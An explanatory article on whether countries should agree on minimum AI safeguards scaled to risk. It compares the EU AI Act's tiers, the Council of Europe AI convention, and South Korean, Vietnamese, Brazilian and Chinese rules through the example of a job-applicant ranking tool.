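# International minimum safeguards for AI and whether they should depend on how risky the use is

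## What an international baseline for AI safeguards would be

An international baseline for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of minimum safeguards that several countries agree to require, though each may require more. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system, such as a test before release or a person who can overrule the system's decisions. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether countries need a common baseline, which systems it should cover first, and whether it can apply to systems built on another continent.

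The question comes up because AI products cross borders more easily than laws do. The OECD, an economic organisation whose members are mostly rich democracies, counts more than 2,200 AI policy initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations. In its submission to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, it warned that differing definitions, risk classifications and reporting duties can raise costs for developers and users and weaken efforts to reduce risk. It said inconsistent rules may also slow the spread of useful AI, particularly among small firms and public bodies.

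Many proposals for a baseline also make the safeguards depend on how risky a use is, which regulators call a risk-based approach. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces the approach's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought heavy regulation was holding industry back and wanted regulators to focus their limited time where it mattered most. Drawing on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, Fry says such a regulator must decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and match rules and resources to those categories. In AI law, the categories are usually risk tiers, or classes of uses that carry the same duties. Evidence can help with the assessment, but whose interests count and how much risk to tolerate are political choices that two countries can make differently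 in good faith.

### Three claims in one proposal

The proposal for a risk-based international baseline runs together three claims:

1. Countries should agree on minimum safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.
2. They should later extend these safeguards to moderate-risk uses.
3. The safeguards should apply wherever a company develops or deploys the system.

A high-risk use is one that a law allows only under its strictest rules, so the list of high-risk uses differs from law to law. A moderate-risk use may cause real but less serious harm. An example might be a shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy.

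Someone could accept one of these claims and reject another. They might want common rules for AI in hospitals and courts but reject the extension because they think ordinary consumer law deals well enough with a bad chatbot. Someone else might favour an agreement among willing countries but object when those countries apply it to companies in places that never signed. The claim about geography doesn't depend on an agreement, since a country with a large market can set conditions for foreign sellers on its own. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach, meaning the application of a country's law to companies or conduct outside its borders.

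### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in country A builds software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The software runs on servers in country B. An employer in country C pays for access, feeds in 400 applications and interviews the top ten candidates. The candidate ranked 240th hears nothing more and does not know why.

Recruitment is a fair test case because European Union lawmakers already treat it as serious. Fry lists employment among the high-risk uses under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

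As *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises EU law, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and distributes it under its own brand, while a deployer uses the system in its own operations. The company in A is the provider and the employer in C is the deployer. The hosting company in B only supplies machines, so on these definitions it is neither. Lawmakers separate the roles because providers and deployers control different things. The provider chose the training data and can change the design, but only the employer knows whether anybody opens the file of the candidate in 240th place.

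An application also differs from the model underneath it. An application, or use, is an AI system put to a particular purpose, in this case ranking job applicants. The company in A may well have built it on a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks and which another company trained. The same model might also write advertising copy and answer chemistry questions. A rule about applications would cover the ranking tool but not the advertising copy. A rule about models would apply to the company that trained the model, whatever its customers did with it. It might take effect only above a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability, or of a stand-in such as the amount of computing used in training, at which extra safeguards begin. Rules of that kind mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

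### What the baseline could contain

Nine safeguards make up a plausible menu. An agreement could include all of them or only a few.

- *Risk assessment.* Before a system goes into use, the companies responsible for it work out whom it could harm, how badly, and how likely that is.
- *Testing before release.* The provider checks the finished system against set criteria, for instance whether it ranks equally qualified men and women alike.
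- *Documentation.* The provider writes down what the system is for, what data went into it and where it tends to fail.
- *Logging.* The system keeps a record of its inputs and outputs, so that someone can later reconstruct a particular decision.
- *Human oversight.* A person with enough time, knowledge and authority can disagree with the system and overrule it.
- *Security.* The companies that build, host and use the system protect it and its data against theft and tampering.
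- *Incident reporting.* Companies tell an authority when a system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- *A way to complain.* A person whom the system has affected can challenge the result before somebody who has the power to change it.
- *Power to withdraw a system.* An authority can order a company to stop selling or using a system that breaks the rules.

In the hiring example, these duties are split among three countries, with testing and documentation in A, logs in B, and oversight and the complaint in C. The candidate's complaint will make no progress if the employer can't get the test results from A or the log of that day's ranking from B. This is a practical reason for some kind of international arrangement, even for people who dislike the idea of a common baseline.

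### Binding or voluntary, identical or merely compatible

Breaking a binding rule has legal consequences, while a voluntary rule relies on reputation, customers or goodwill. In international agreements, this distinction applies separately to states and to companies. A treaty binds states, but binding companies usually takes a national law. A state can therefore have a binding duty to address an AI risk and fulfil it by asking companies to act voluntarily. Conversely, a voluntary technical standard becomes binding in practice once a law or a purchasing contract requires it.

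Countries can also choose how closely their rules should match. Harmonisation means making the rules the same, so that A and C have one testing rule and a single test satisfies both. Interoperable rules differ but are designed so that one country can use another's documents, test results and incident reports. C's regulator could then read A's test report in familiar terms and a familiar format, and ask only for what is missing. Under mutual recognition, C would accept A's test or certificate as if it were its own. Short of full harmonisation, this saves the provider the most duplicated work, but it requires C to trust A's inspectors completely.

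The check is often a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body verifies that a system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. A baseline is compatible with any of these arrangements because it sets only minimum requirements. For example, two countries could both require testing before release and still refuse to accept each other's test reports.

Some groundwork for interoperability exists. The OECD has published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and many national and regional approaches reflect its definition of an AI system.

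### What already exists

In 2019 the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which cover matters such as transparency, accountability and human oversight and include recommendations for governments. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In October 2023 the G7 group of large advanced economies adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. As the news site AlgeriaTech points out, none of these texts can create legal obligations for states. The OECD runs a reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, but participation was modest in the first round in 2025, when the OECD counted 25 reports from 9 organisations.

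The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing a system's effects on people and society. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them.

The closest thing to a binding baseline is a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024) and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Like a baseline, it sets duties for every party and lets each party grant wider protection. Parties must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and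 reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, they must ensure that the system is documented, that the people affected get enough information to contest a decision, and that those people can complain to an authority. Each party also needs an independent body to oversee compliance.

The convention is looser on other items in the list of nine. It calls for testing before first use only "where appropriate", and it mentions security as something a party's measures "could include". It has no express duty to keep logs or report incidents to an authority. It does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use.

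The convention requires measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is. It leaves the grading to each party and does not list high-risk uses. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, which is a guide to the convention and not an authoritative interpretation, mentions staff recruitment among the settings where AI could lead to human rights violations, but it attaches no particular duties to recruitment.

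How the convention would apply to the hiring tool depends on the employer. If C is a party and the employer is a city council, C must apply the convention to it. If the employer is a private firm, C must still "address" the risks but may choose how, and according to the explanatory report voluntary measures can be enough. Each party has to declare its choice. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents and concludes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the negotiations lowered the level of protection. Letting parties choose how to deal with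 private companies leaves a large gap in a baseline, because private companies make and use so many of the systems in question.

The convention is also not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU. The treaty can bind signatories only if they ratify it, and only the EU had done so, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The treaty then takes effect after a waiting period of just over three months, so even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

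| Instrument | Adopted | What it contains | Whom it binds in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Principles for trustworthy AI and recommendations to governments | Nobody |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Ethical principles and policy advice for member states | Nobody |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 2023 | Conduct for developers of advanced AI, with a voluntary reporting scheme | Nobody |
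| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Risk management, documentation, complaints and independent oversight | Nobody yet: 21 signatories and one ratification (the EU) by 23 October 2026; five needed |
| ISO/IEC standards | Various years | Procedures for managing AI and assessing its effects | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them |

No universal binding baseline exists, and the convention would not be one even after it takes effect. Neither China nor India took part in negotiating it, and states that did not take part can join only by invitation, with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Wider schemes remain proposals. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), for example, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Finlay call for a UN "common reference baseline" that would draw on the existing texts.

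There are four positions on whether countries should share a baseline of AI safeguards and what it should cover. Supporters of a high-risk baseline want countries to agree first on safeguards for the uses that can do the most damage, such as hiring or medical care, and to extend them to moderate-risk uses later. Supporters of universal safeguards would apply a few basic requirements to every AI system from the start, whatever its purpose. A third group would base safeguards on what a model can do, so that the most capable models face the strictest requirements regardless of who uses them or why. Advocates of compatible national rules would have no common baseline. They would let each country write its own law but make the paperwork, tests and incident reports usable across borders.

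## How existing laws sort AI uses by risk

The EU's AI Act is the most elaborate attempt so far to write risk tiers into law, and several other countries have borrowed its terms. The original text, archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Lawmakers did most of the weighing in advance and wrote lists of practices, products and uses. To find its system's tier, a company mainly has to check whether the system is on one of these lists.

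European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, shows the Act's risk categories as a pyramid. Prohibited practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems, which the guide labels "not regulated". General-purpose models have separate duties that depend on their capabilities.

Companies need help working out how the short lists apply to so many products. The Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but only a draft has appeared, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of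 the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is still the best evidence of how regulators will read the Act, and it includes worked examples of hiring software.

### Banned practices

A company starts with Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans ten practices in the amended text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, has the full list. The banned practices include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause them significant harm. The two newest bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material and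 AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Most of the bans come with conditions. The Act forbids using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime, but police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts. They may also use live face recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. The top tier therefore covers particular practices, and whether a technology is legal can depend on the setting.

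Article 5 does not stop the company in country A from ranking applicants by their CVs. But the company could not add a video interview that inferred candidates' emotions from their faces, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover judging the tone of a cover letter, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and the words on a page are not biometric.

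### Safety parts of regulated products

Article 6 then offers two routes into the high-risk tier. The route in Article 6(1) depends on Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and so on. An AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

- it is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one
- the law in question requires an outside body to check the product before sale.

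A safety component is a part that prevents or reduces danger, or whose failure would create danger. The European Commission illustrates the failure test with household heating. Software that tunes combustion in a gas appliance to save energy is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. Software that schedules heating around a family's habits is not, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, gives a connected toy that recommends music as another example outside the high-risk tier.

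EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the old wording risked making more systems high-risk than was justified. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The gas example should still qualify.

This route saves lawmakers a lot of work, because product regulators have already decided which lifts and medical devices need an outside inspection. It doesn't cover software that can ruin someone's prospects without injuring them, so the Act needs another list for such software.

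### Listed uses such as hiring, credit and policing

That list is Annex III, and Article 6(2) classifies the systems on it as high-risk. It covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Each area has an exhaustive list of specific uses, so a system isn't high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas.

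The list can treat similar uses differently. It includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores a company's. In policing, it includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend. The European Commission reasons that an accounting firm using AI to spot money laundering is not doing law enforcement in this sense, because the firm is meeting its own legal duty rather than acting on behalf of the police.

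The employment entry covers targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. One of the Commission's examples is almost identical to the tool from country A, which compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and rankings such as a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can review and override the ranking. In the Commission's reading, human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, since human oversight is one of the law's requirements for systems that are already on it.

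Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider considerable influence over how its system is classified, which the draft tries to limit. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Forbidding a use in the terms of service doesn't help if the sales material encourages it. An employer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. If C's employer used an ordinary office chatbot to rank its 400 applications, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even though it wrote no software.

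The classification can also depend on who uses the system. Under the draft, an employment agency's software that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. Software that a jobseeker runs herself to rank vacancies is not on the list, even if it works in much the same way, because it operates outside the recruitment process.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of parliament, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as a use already listed. It must consider, among other things, how many people a system could affect, whether they can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them and whether the harm is reversible. These criteria are the closest the Act comes to measuring risk. They guide the Commission when it edits the list, but a company can't use them to argue that its own system should be taken off it.

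### The Article 6(3) exemption

A company can get out another way. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it has no material influence on a decision. The provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews
- improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed report
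- looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result, as in an audit of anonymised hiring records
- prepares for an assessment without making one, such as finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt. The European Commission says there is no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, and accepts that some risk may remain. But it wants regulators to read the conditions narrowly, so software that labels documents as more or less useful goes beyond a procedural task. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a ranking tool into modules that look harmless, because the Commission would assess the modules together.

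Despite this exemption, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as performance at work or reliability. A tool that ranks applicants by their likely suitability profiles them. It would fail the four conditions anyway, since the ranking influences the decision, but the profiling rule leaves no room to argue that it is exempt. Faegre Drinker expects the rule to cover many tools in human resources, finance and advertising, even if their tasks look narrow.

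The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to register, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. A regulator can later ask for the provider's written reasons, overrule its decision and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

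### Transparency duties and everything else

Under the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. A system can belong to two tiers, although the pyramid commonly used to illustrate the Act shows transparency as a separate one. For example, a chatbot that interviews candidates and scores their answers would be high-risk, and its provider would also have to make sure candidates know it is AI.

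Below this tier, the Act requires very little. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, as they must at every tier, and the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Uses described as "not regulated" under the Act are still subject to other laws on privacy, discrimination, product safety and consumer rights.

### What high-risk status requires in the EU

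The main requirements for a high-risk system are in Articles 9 to 15, and most of the work falls on the provider.

- *Article 9, risk management.* The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the system before sale against measures it has set in advance. It repeats the process for as long as the system is in use.
- *Article 10, data.* Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination.
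- *Article 11, documentation.* The provider draws up a technical file that lets an authority assess whether the system complies.
- *Article 12, logging.* The system must be able to record events automatically.
- *Article 13, instructions.* The deployer gets clear information on what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it may fail.
- *Article 14, human oversight.* The design must let a person understand the output, disregard it, and stop the system.
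- *Article 15, accuracy and security.* The system must perform consistently and resist errors and attacks.

The law leaves many of these standards open. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but neither gives a figure. For a ranking tool, someone still has to decide how large a score gap between equally qualified men and women is acceptable.

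The provider must also run a quality management system, keep the technical file for ten years, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, report serious incidents, and fix or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark, and register the system in the EU database.

The deployer's duties are lighter. If C's employer were in the EU, it would have to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system's performance and keep the logs it controls. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. The candidate in 240th place could then ask for an explanation of the ranking's role in the decision and complain to a regulator. The Act does not entitle her to a fresh decision, so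 she would have to seek one under data protection or discrimination law. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score borrowers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use the system, but an ordinary private employer need not.

For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to examine the ranking tool before an employer buys it. Outside bodies check the regulated products under Annex I, and some biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can examine any system later.

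Self-assessment works better when providers have a detailed standard to assess against. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. European Parliament Research found that only one such standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, with the rest still in development. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing. The duties will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, so the EU tier that governments most often treat as a model has yet to operate in practice.

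### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main category, "high-impact" AI, covers systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that companies or public bodies use in fields the Act names. These fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, criminal investigations that use biometric data, and school assessment. They also include judgements that greatly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening.

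This resembles Annex III, but the consequences are milder. The business that offers the system must manage risks, prepare to explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of what it did. It must also tell users in advance that the service relies on high-impact AI, and it should try to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act has no list of banned practices, and the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

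The business assesses for itself whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm its assessment. Ministry guidance gives weight to whether a person really makes the final decision, which could keep some hiring tools out of the category. Under the EU draft, by contrast, a recruiter's power to override the tool does not affect its classification. The Korean Act also places most of its duties on businesses that develop AI or offer services built on it. An employer that only uses the ranking tool internally is probably a "user" with few duties.

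### Vietnam's three tiers

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk tiers and prohibits certain acts in a separate article. A high-risk system is one that could significantly harm life, health, people's lawful rights, the public interest or national security. The Prime Minister issues the list of high-risk systems and decides which of them need a certificate from an outside body before use. For the others, the provider may assess conformity itself or hire someone to do it. The duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight and incident handling.

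The medium tier covers systems that could confuse, influence or manipulate users who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content. It doesn't cover moderate harm in general, although the name suggests that it would. A shop's chatbot belongs in this tier because a customer may take it for a person, not because it may get the refund policy wrong.

The tier still carries duties. The provider must classify the system before release, keep a file that supports the classification and notify the science ministry of the result. If an authority asks, the provider must explain the system's purpose, how it works in general terms, its main types of input data and its safety measures, but need not hand over source code or trade secrets. Deployers must be ready to account for how they run the system and handle incidents. Authorities can supervise the tier through reports,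 sample checks or independent assessments. They mostly examine low-risk systems only after a complaint, an incident or signs of a breach.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not passed it by the end of 2025. The Senate's text follows the European pattern by prohibiting uses that pose "excessive" risks and listing others as high-risk. The high-risk uses include recruiting, screening and evaluating candidates, and making decisions about promotion.

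Companies responsible for a high-risk system would have to test it, document it, take steps against discriminatory bias, provide for human oversight and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of the system's likely effects on people's rights. The bill would give individuals more rights than the EU Act does. Anyone affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review. If deputies adopted the bill unchanged, the candidate ranked 240th would be better protected under it than under any of the laws above.

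### China's rules by type of service

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular technologies, not a general AI law with risk tiers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued rules for recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), for "deep synthesis" such as face swapping (2023) and for generative AI services offered to the public (2023). Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the regulator. This is a kind of risk ranking, concerned largely with information and social stability.

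These rules mostly don't cover an employer's internal ranking tool, but the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does. Under that law, an organisation that makes automated decisions about people must assess the impact beforehand and keep the record for at least three years. It must also make the process transparent and the results fair. People can demand an explanation of a decision that greatly affects them, and can refuse one made by a machine alone.

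Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, comes closer to a general system of tiers. It proposes grading risk by where an organisation uses the AI, how capable the system is and how widely people use it. This combines uses and model capabilities, which the EU's pyramid keeps separate. The framework is guidance, and a grade creates no legal duties by itself.

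### The hiring tool under five systems

The table assumes that the provider sells the ranking tool in each place and that a private employer uses it there.

| System | Tier | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | High-risk; profiling rules out the exemption | Provider: Articles 9 to 15, conformity assessment and registration. Employer: oversight, monitoring, logs and notice to applicants | The provider before sale; market surveillance authorities afterwards |
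| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Probably high-impact; less clear if a person really decides | Risk management, explanation, user protection, oversight, documents and advance notice | The business, which may ask the ministry to confirm the category |
| Vietnam's AI law (in force) | High if the government's list covers it; otherwise probably low | If high: risk management, data quality, documents, logs, oversight and conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside body where the list requires a certificate |
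| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 (Senate text) | High-risk | Testing, documents, bias measures, impact assessment, and rights to explanation and human review | The company, under the supervision of regulators |
| China (in force) | No legal tier | Under the privacy law: impact assessment, transparency, fairness and explanation | The employer; the authorities can investigate |

Three of the five systems classify hiring as a serious use, but none clearly requires an outside inspection before an employer starts using AI to rank people. A baseline of self-assessment, documentation and human oversight for hiring tools would therefore require fairly little change from these legislatures, although mandatory outside testing would be new to nearly all of them.

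### What the laws require below high risk

Fewer duties apply to less serious uses, such as the shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy. Under the EU Act, the shop's customers must know that they are talking to a machine, but nobody has to test the answers, keep logs or report the mistake. South Korea also requires notice and labels for generative AI, but little else for an ordinary chatbot. The Brazilian text would give people some general rights, such as knowing that they are interacting with AI, but would reserve most company duties for high-risk systems.

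Vietnam is the only one of the five with a named middle tier that carries duties beyond disclosure, mostly to classify, notify and answer questions. China can be stricter with a chatbot than with a hiring tool, since a public generative service may need a security assessment and a filing, but these requirements depend on the type of service rather than a moderate risk tier.

None of these laws applies a lighter version of the high-risk safeguards, such as a short test and a basic incident log, to uses that cause real but lesser harm. Countries that wanted to extend a baseline to moderate-risk uses could borrow Vietnam's notification procedure, but they would have to define the tier and write most of the other duties themselves.

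## The case for starting with high-risk uses and extending later

Supporters of a high-risk baseline want countries to start where their laws already overlap, as several do on hiring tools, and use the experience to decide what less serious uses need. Their argument has four premises:

1. A small number of uses cause much of the serious harm.
2. Regulators and companies have limited time and expertise, so they should concentrate on those uses.
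3. Countries can agree on a short list of grave uses sooner than on rules for AI in general.
4. Experience with those uses will show which safeguards are worth requiring elsewhere.

### Where the harm occurs

The evidence that harm is concentrated in high-risk uses is mixed. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the sectors most affected in one incident database include information and communication, transport, law enforcement, public administration, health and social work, and retail. Most lists of high-risk uses would include law enforcement and health care, but probably not retail.

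A larger problem is that many incidents involve criminals. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. The largest group, 567 incidents (38%), involved malicious actors. A list of high-risk uses does little about a fraudster who clones someone's voice, because he won't carry out a risk assessment. Supporters can reply that they are targeting hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI lawfully and still hurt people. The tracker also has 314 incidents under system failures and limitations, and 243 under discrimination and toxic content. That reply is fair, but it narrows the premise to harm from lawful use.

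### Limited capacity and easier agreement

The shortage of expertise is easier to show. At the UN's July 2026 session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript produced by speech-recognition software, also records Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology firm that works worldwide, describing the burden on companies. Infosys tried to build an AI model to match requirements across different rulebooks and found it harder than expected. Ahmed said that "transparency" in an ISO standard meant that a model should be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping evidence such as system logs. Companies have to do this matching for every duty in every country, so a short common list would save them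 a good deal of work.

Starting with high-risk uses would also spare many systems from extra rules. An interim report on AI regulation in Australia, which Fry summarises, gives parcel sorting as an example of a use that poses very little risk and needs no extra rules. It is less clear how many systems would be spared. The appliedAI Institute for Europe sorted more than 100 AI systems under the EU's approach, and *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% could not be classified. On those figures, the heavy duties could apply to between 18% and 58% of systems.

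Driverless vehicles provide the best evidence that countries can agree on rules for a single high-risk use. In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, monitor and report how vehicles perform on the road, and fit equipment that records safety data. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

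This precedent is limited because the forum already existed, and because governments agree much less about what makes a hiring decision unfair than they do that a car crash is bad. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry told the Geneva session that no two regulators currently mean the same thing by high-risk AI. She also said that a country may regulate AI strictly in banking and hardly at all in other fields because it has a banking regulator and nobody in charge of the rest. A common list could help, because a government that signed it would have to give someone responsibility for each use.

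The vehicle rules also show how regulators can learn from a first attempt. The working group behind them expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. But those lessons are mostly about cars. If regulators want lessons that apply to a shop's chatbot, the first list should include some software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

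### Matching the burden to the harm

This position rests on proportionality, the principle that the burden of a duty should match the harm it prevents. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain the EU law version in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A measure must be suitable, meaning reasonably effective at achieving a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning that nothing less burdensome would work equally well; and balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues apply the principle to tests of general-purpose models, but the principle works for uses too.

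The same safeguard can be worth requiring for a high-risk use but not for a low-risk one. Suppose a ranking tool handles 100,000 job applications a year and wrongly rejects 1,000 of the applicants. If each lost chance of a job is worth $500, the harm is $500,000 a year. An outside audit that costs $200,000 and halves the errors would prevent $250,000 of harm, so it is worth requiring. Now suppose a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 customers a year, and 1% of them lose $30 because it misstates the refund policy. The harm is $30,000, and the same audit would cost $200,000 to prevent $15,000 of it. A $5,000 test that caught as many errors would be worth requiring. Because the test would work as well as the audit for less money, it would also make the audit unnecessary in the legal sense, whatever the size of the harm.

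The calculation changes with scale. If the chatbot's supplier sold it to enough shops to answer 2 million questions a year, the harm would reach $600,000, and the audit would pay for itself unless the cheaper test were enough. A use can therefore deserve stricter treatment even if the risk to each customer stays the same. The calculation is harder for harms such as discrimination, because people disagree about whether money can represent the loss.

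Company size also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls regulation proportionate when obligations match the risk and organisations have the resources to comply. A $5,000 test is trivial for a multinational but might lead a three-person firm to drop the product.

### Who argued for it in Geneva

Several speakers at the July session defended parts of this position. Leonardo Cervera Navas, a senior official at the authority that supervises AI in the EU's own institutions, summed up the AI Act as "the higher the risk, the higher the care and the supervision". He also compared AI with civil aviation, where he said the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York, and asked countries to agree on some basic global rules for safety and ethics. Supporters of universal safeguards could cite the aviation comparison too, because he didn't limit those basic rules to high-risk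 uses.

Latvia's delegate backed risk-based governance and wanted independent testing of high-risk applications throughout their life cycle. Bangladesh asked for risk-based, innovation-friendly rules within a framework that included binding legal obligations, and for humans to stay involved in high-impact decisions. A speaker from the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence called for a new international instrument with minimum mandatory standards for all countries, but did not say that these should depend on risk.

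The EU's own statement to the wider meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), describes a narrower approach. It says EU legislation "only intervenes where the risk is too high or unacceptable". This slightly overstates the restraint of the AI Act, which also requires providers of ordinary chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is a machine.

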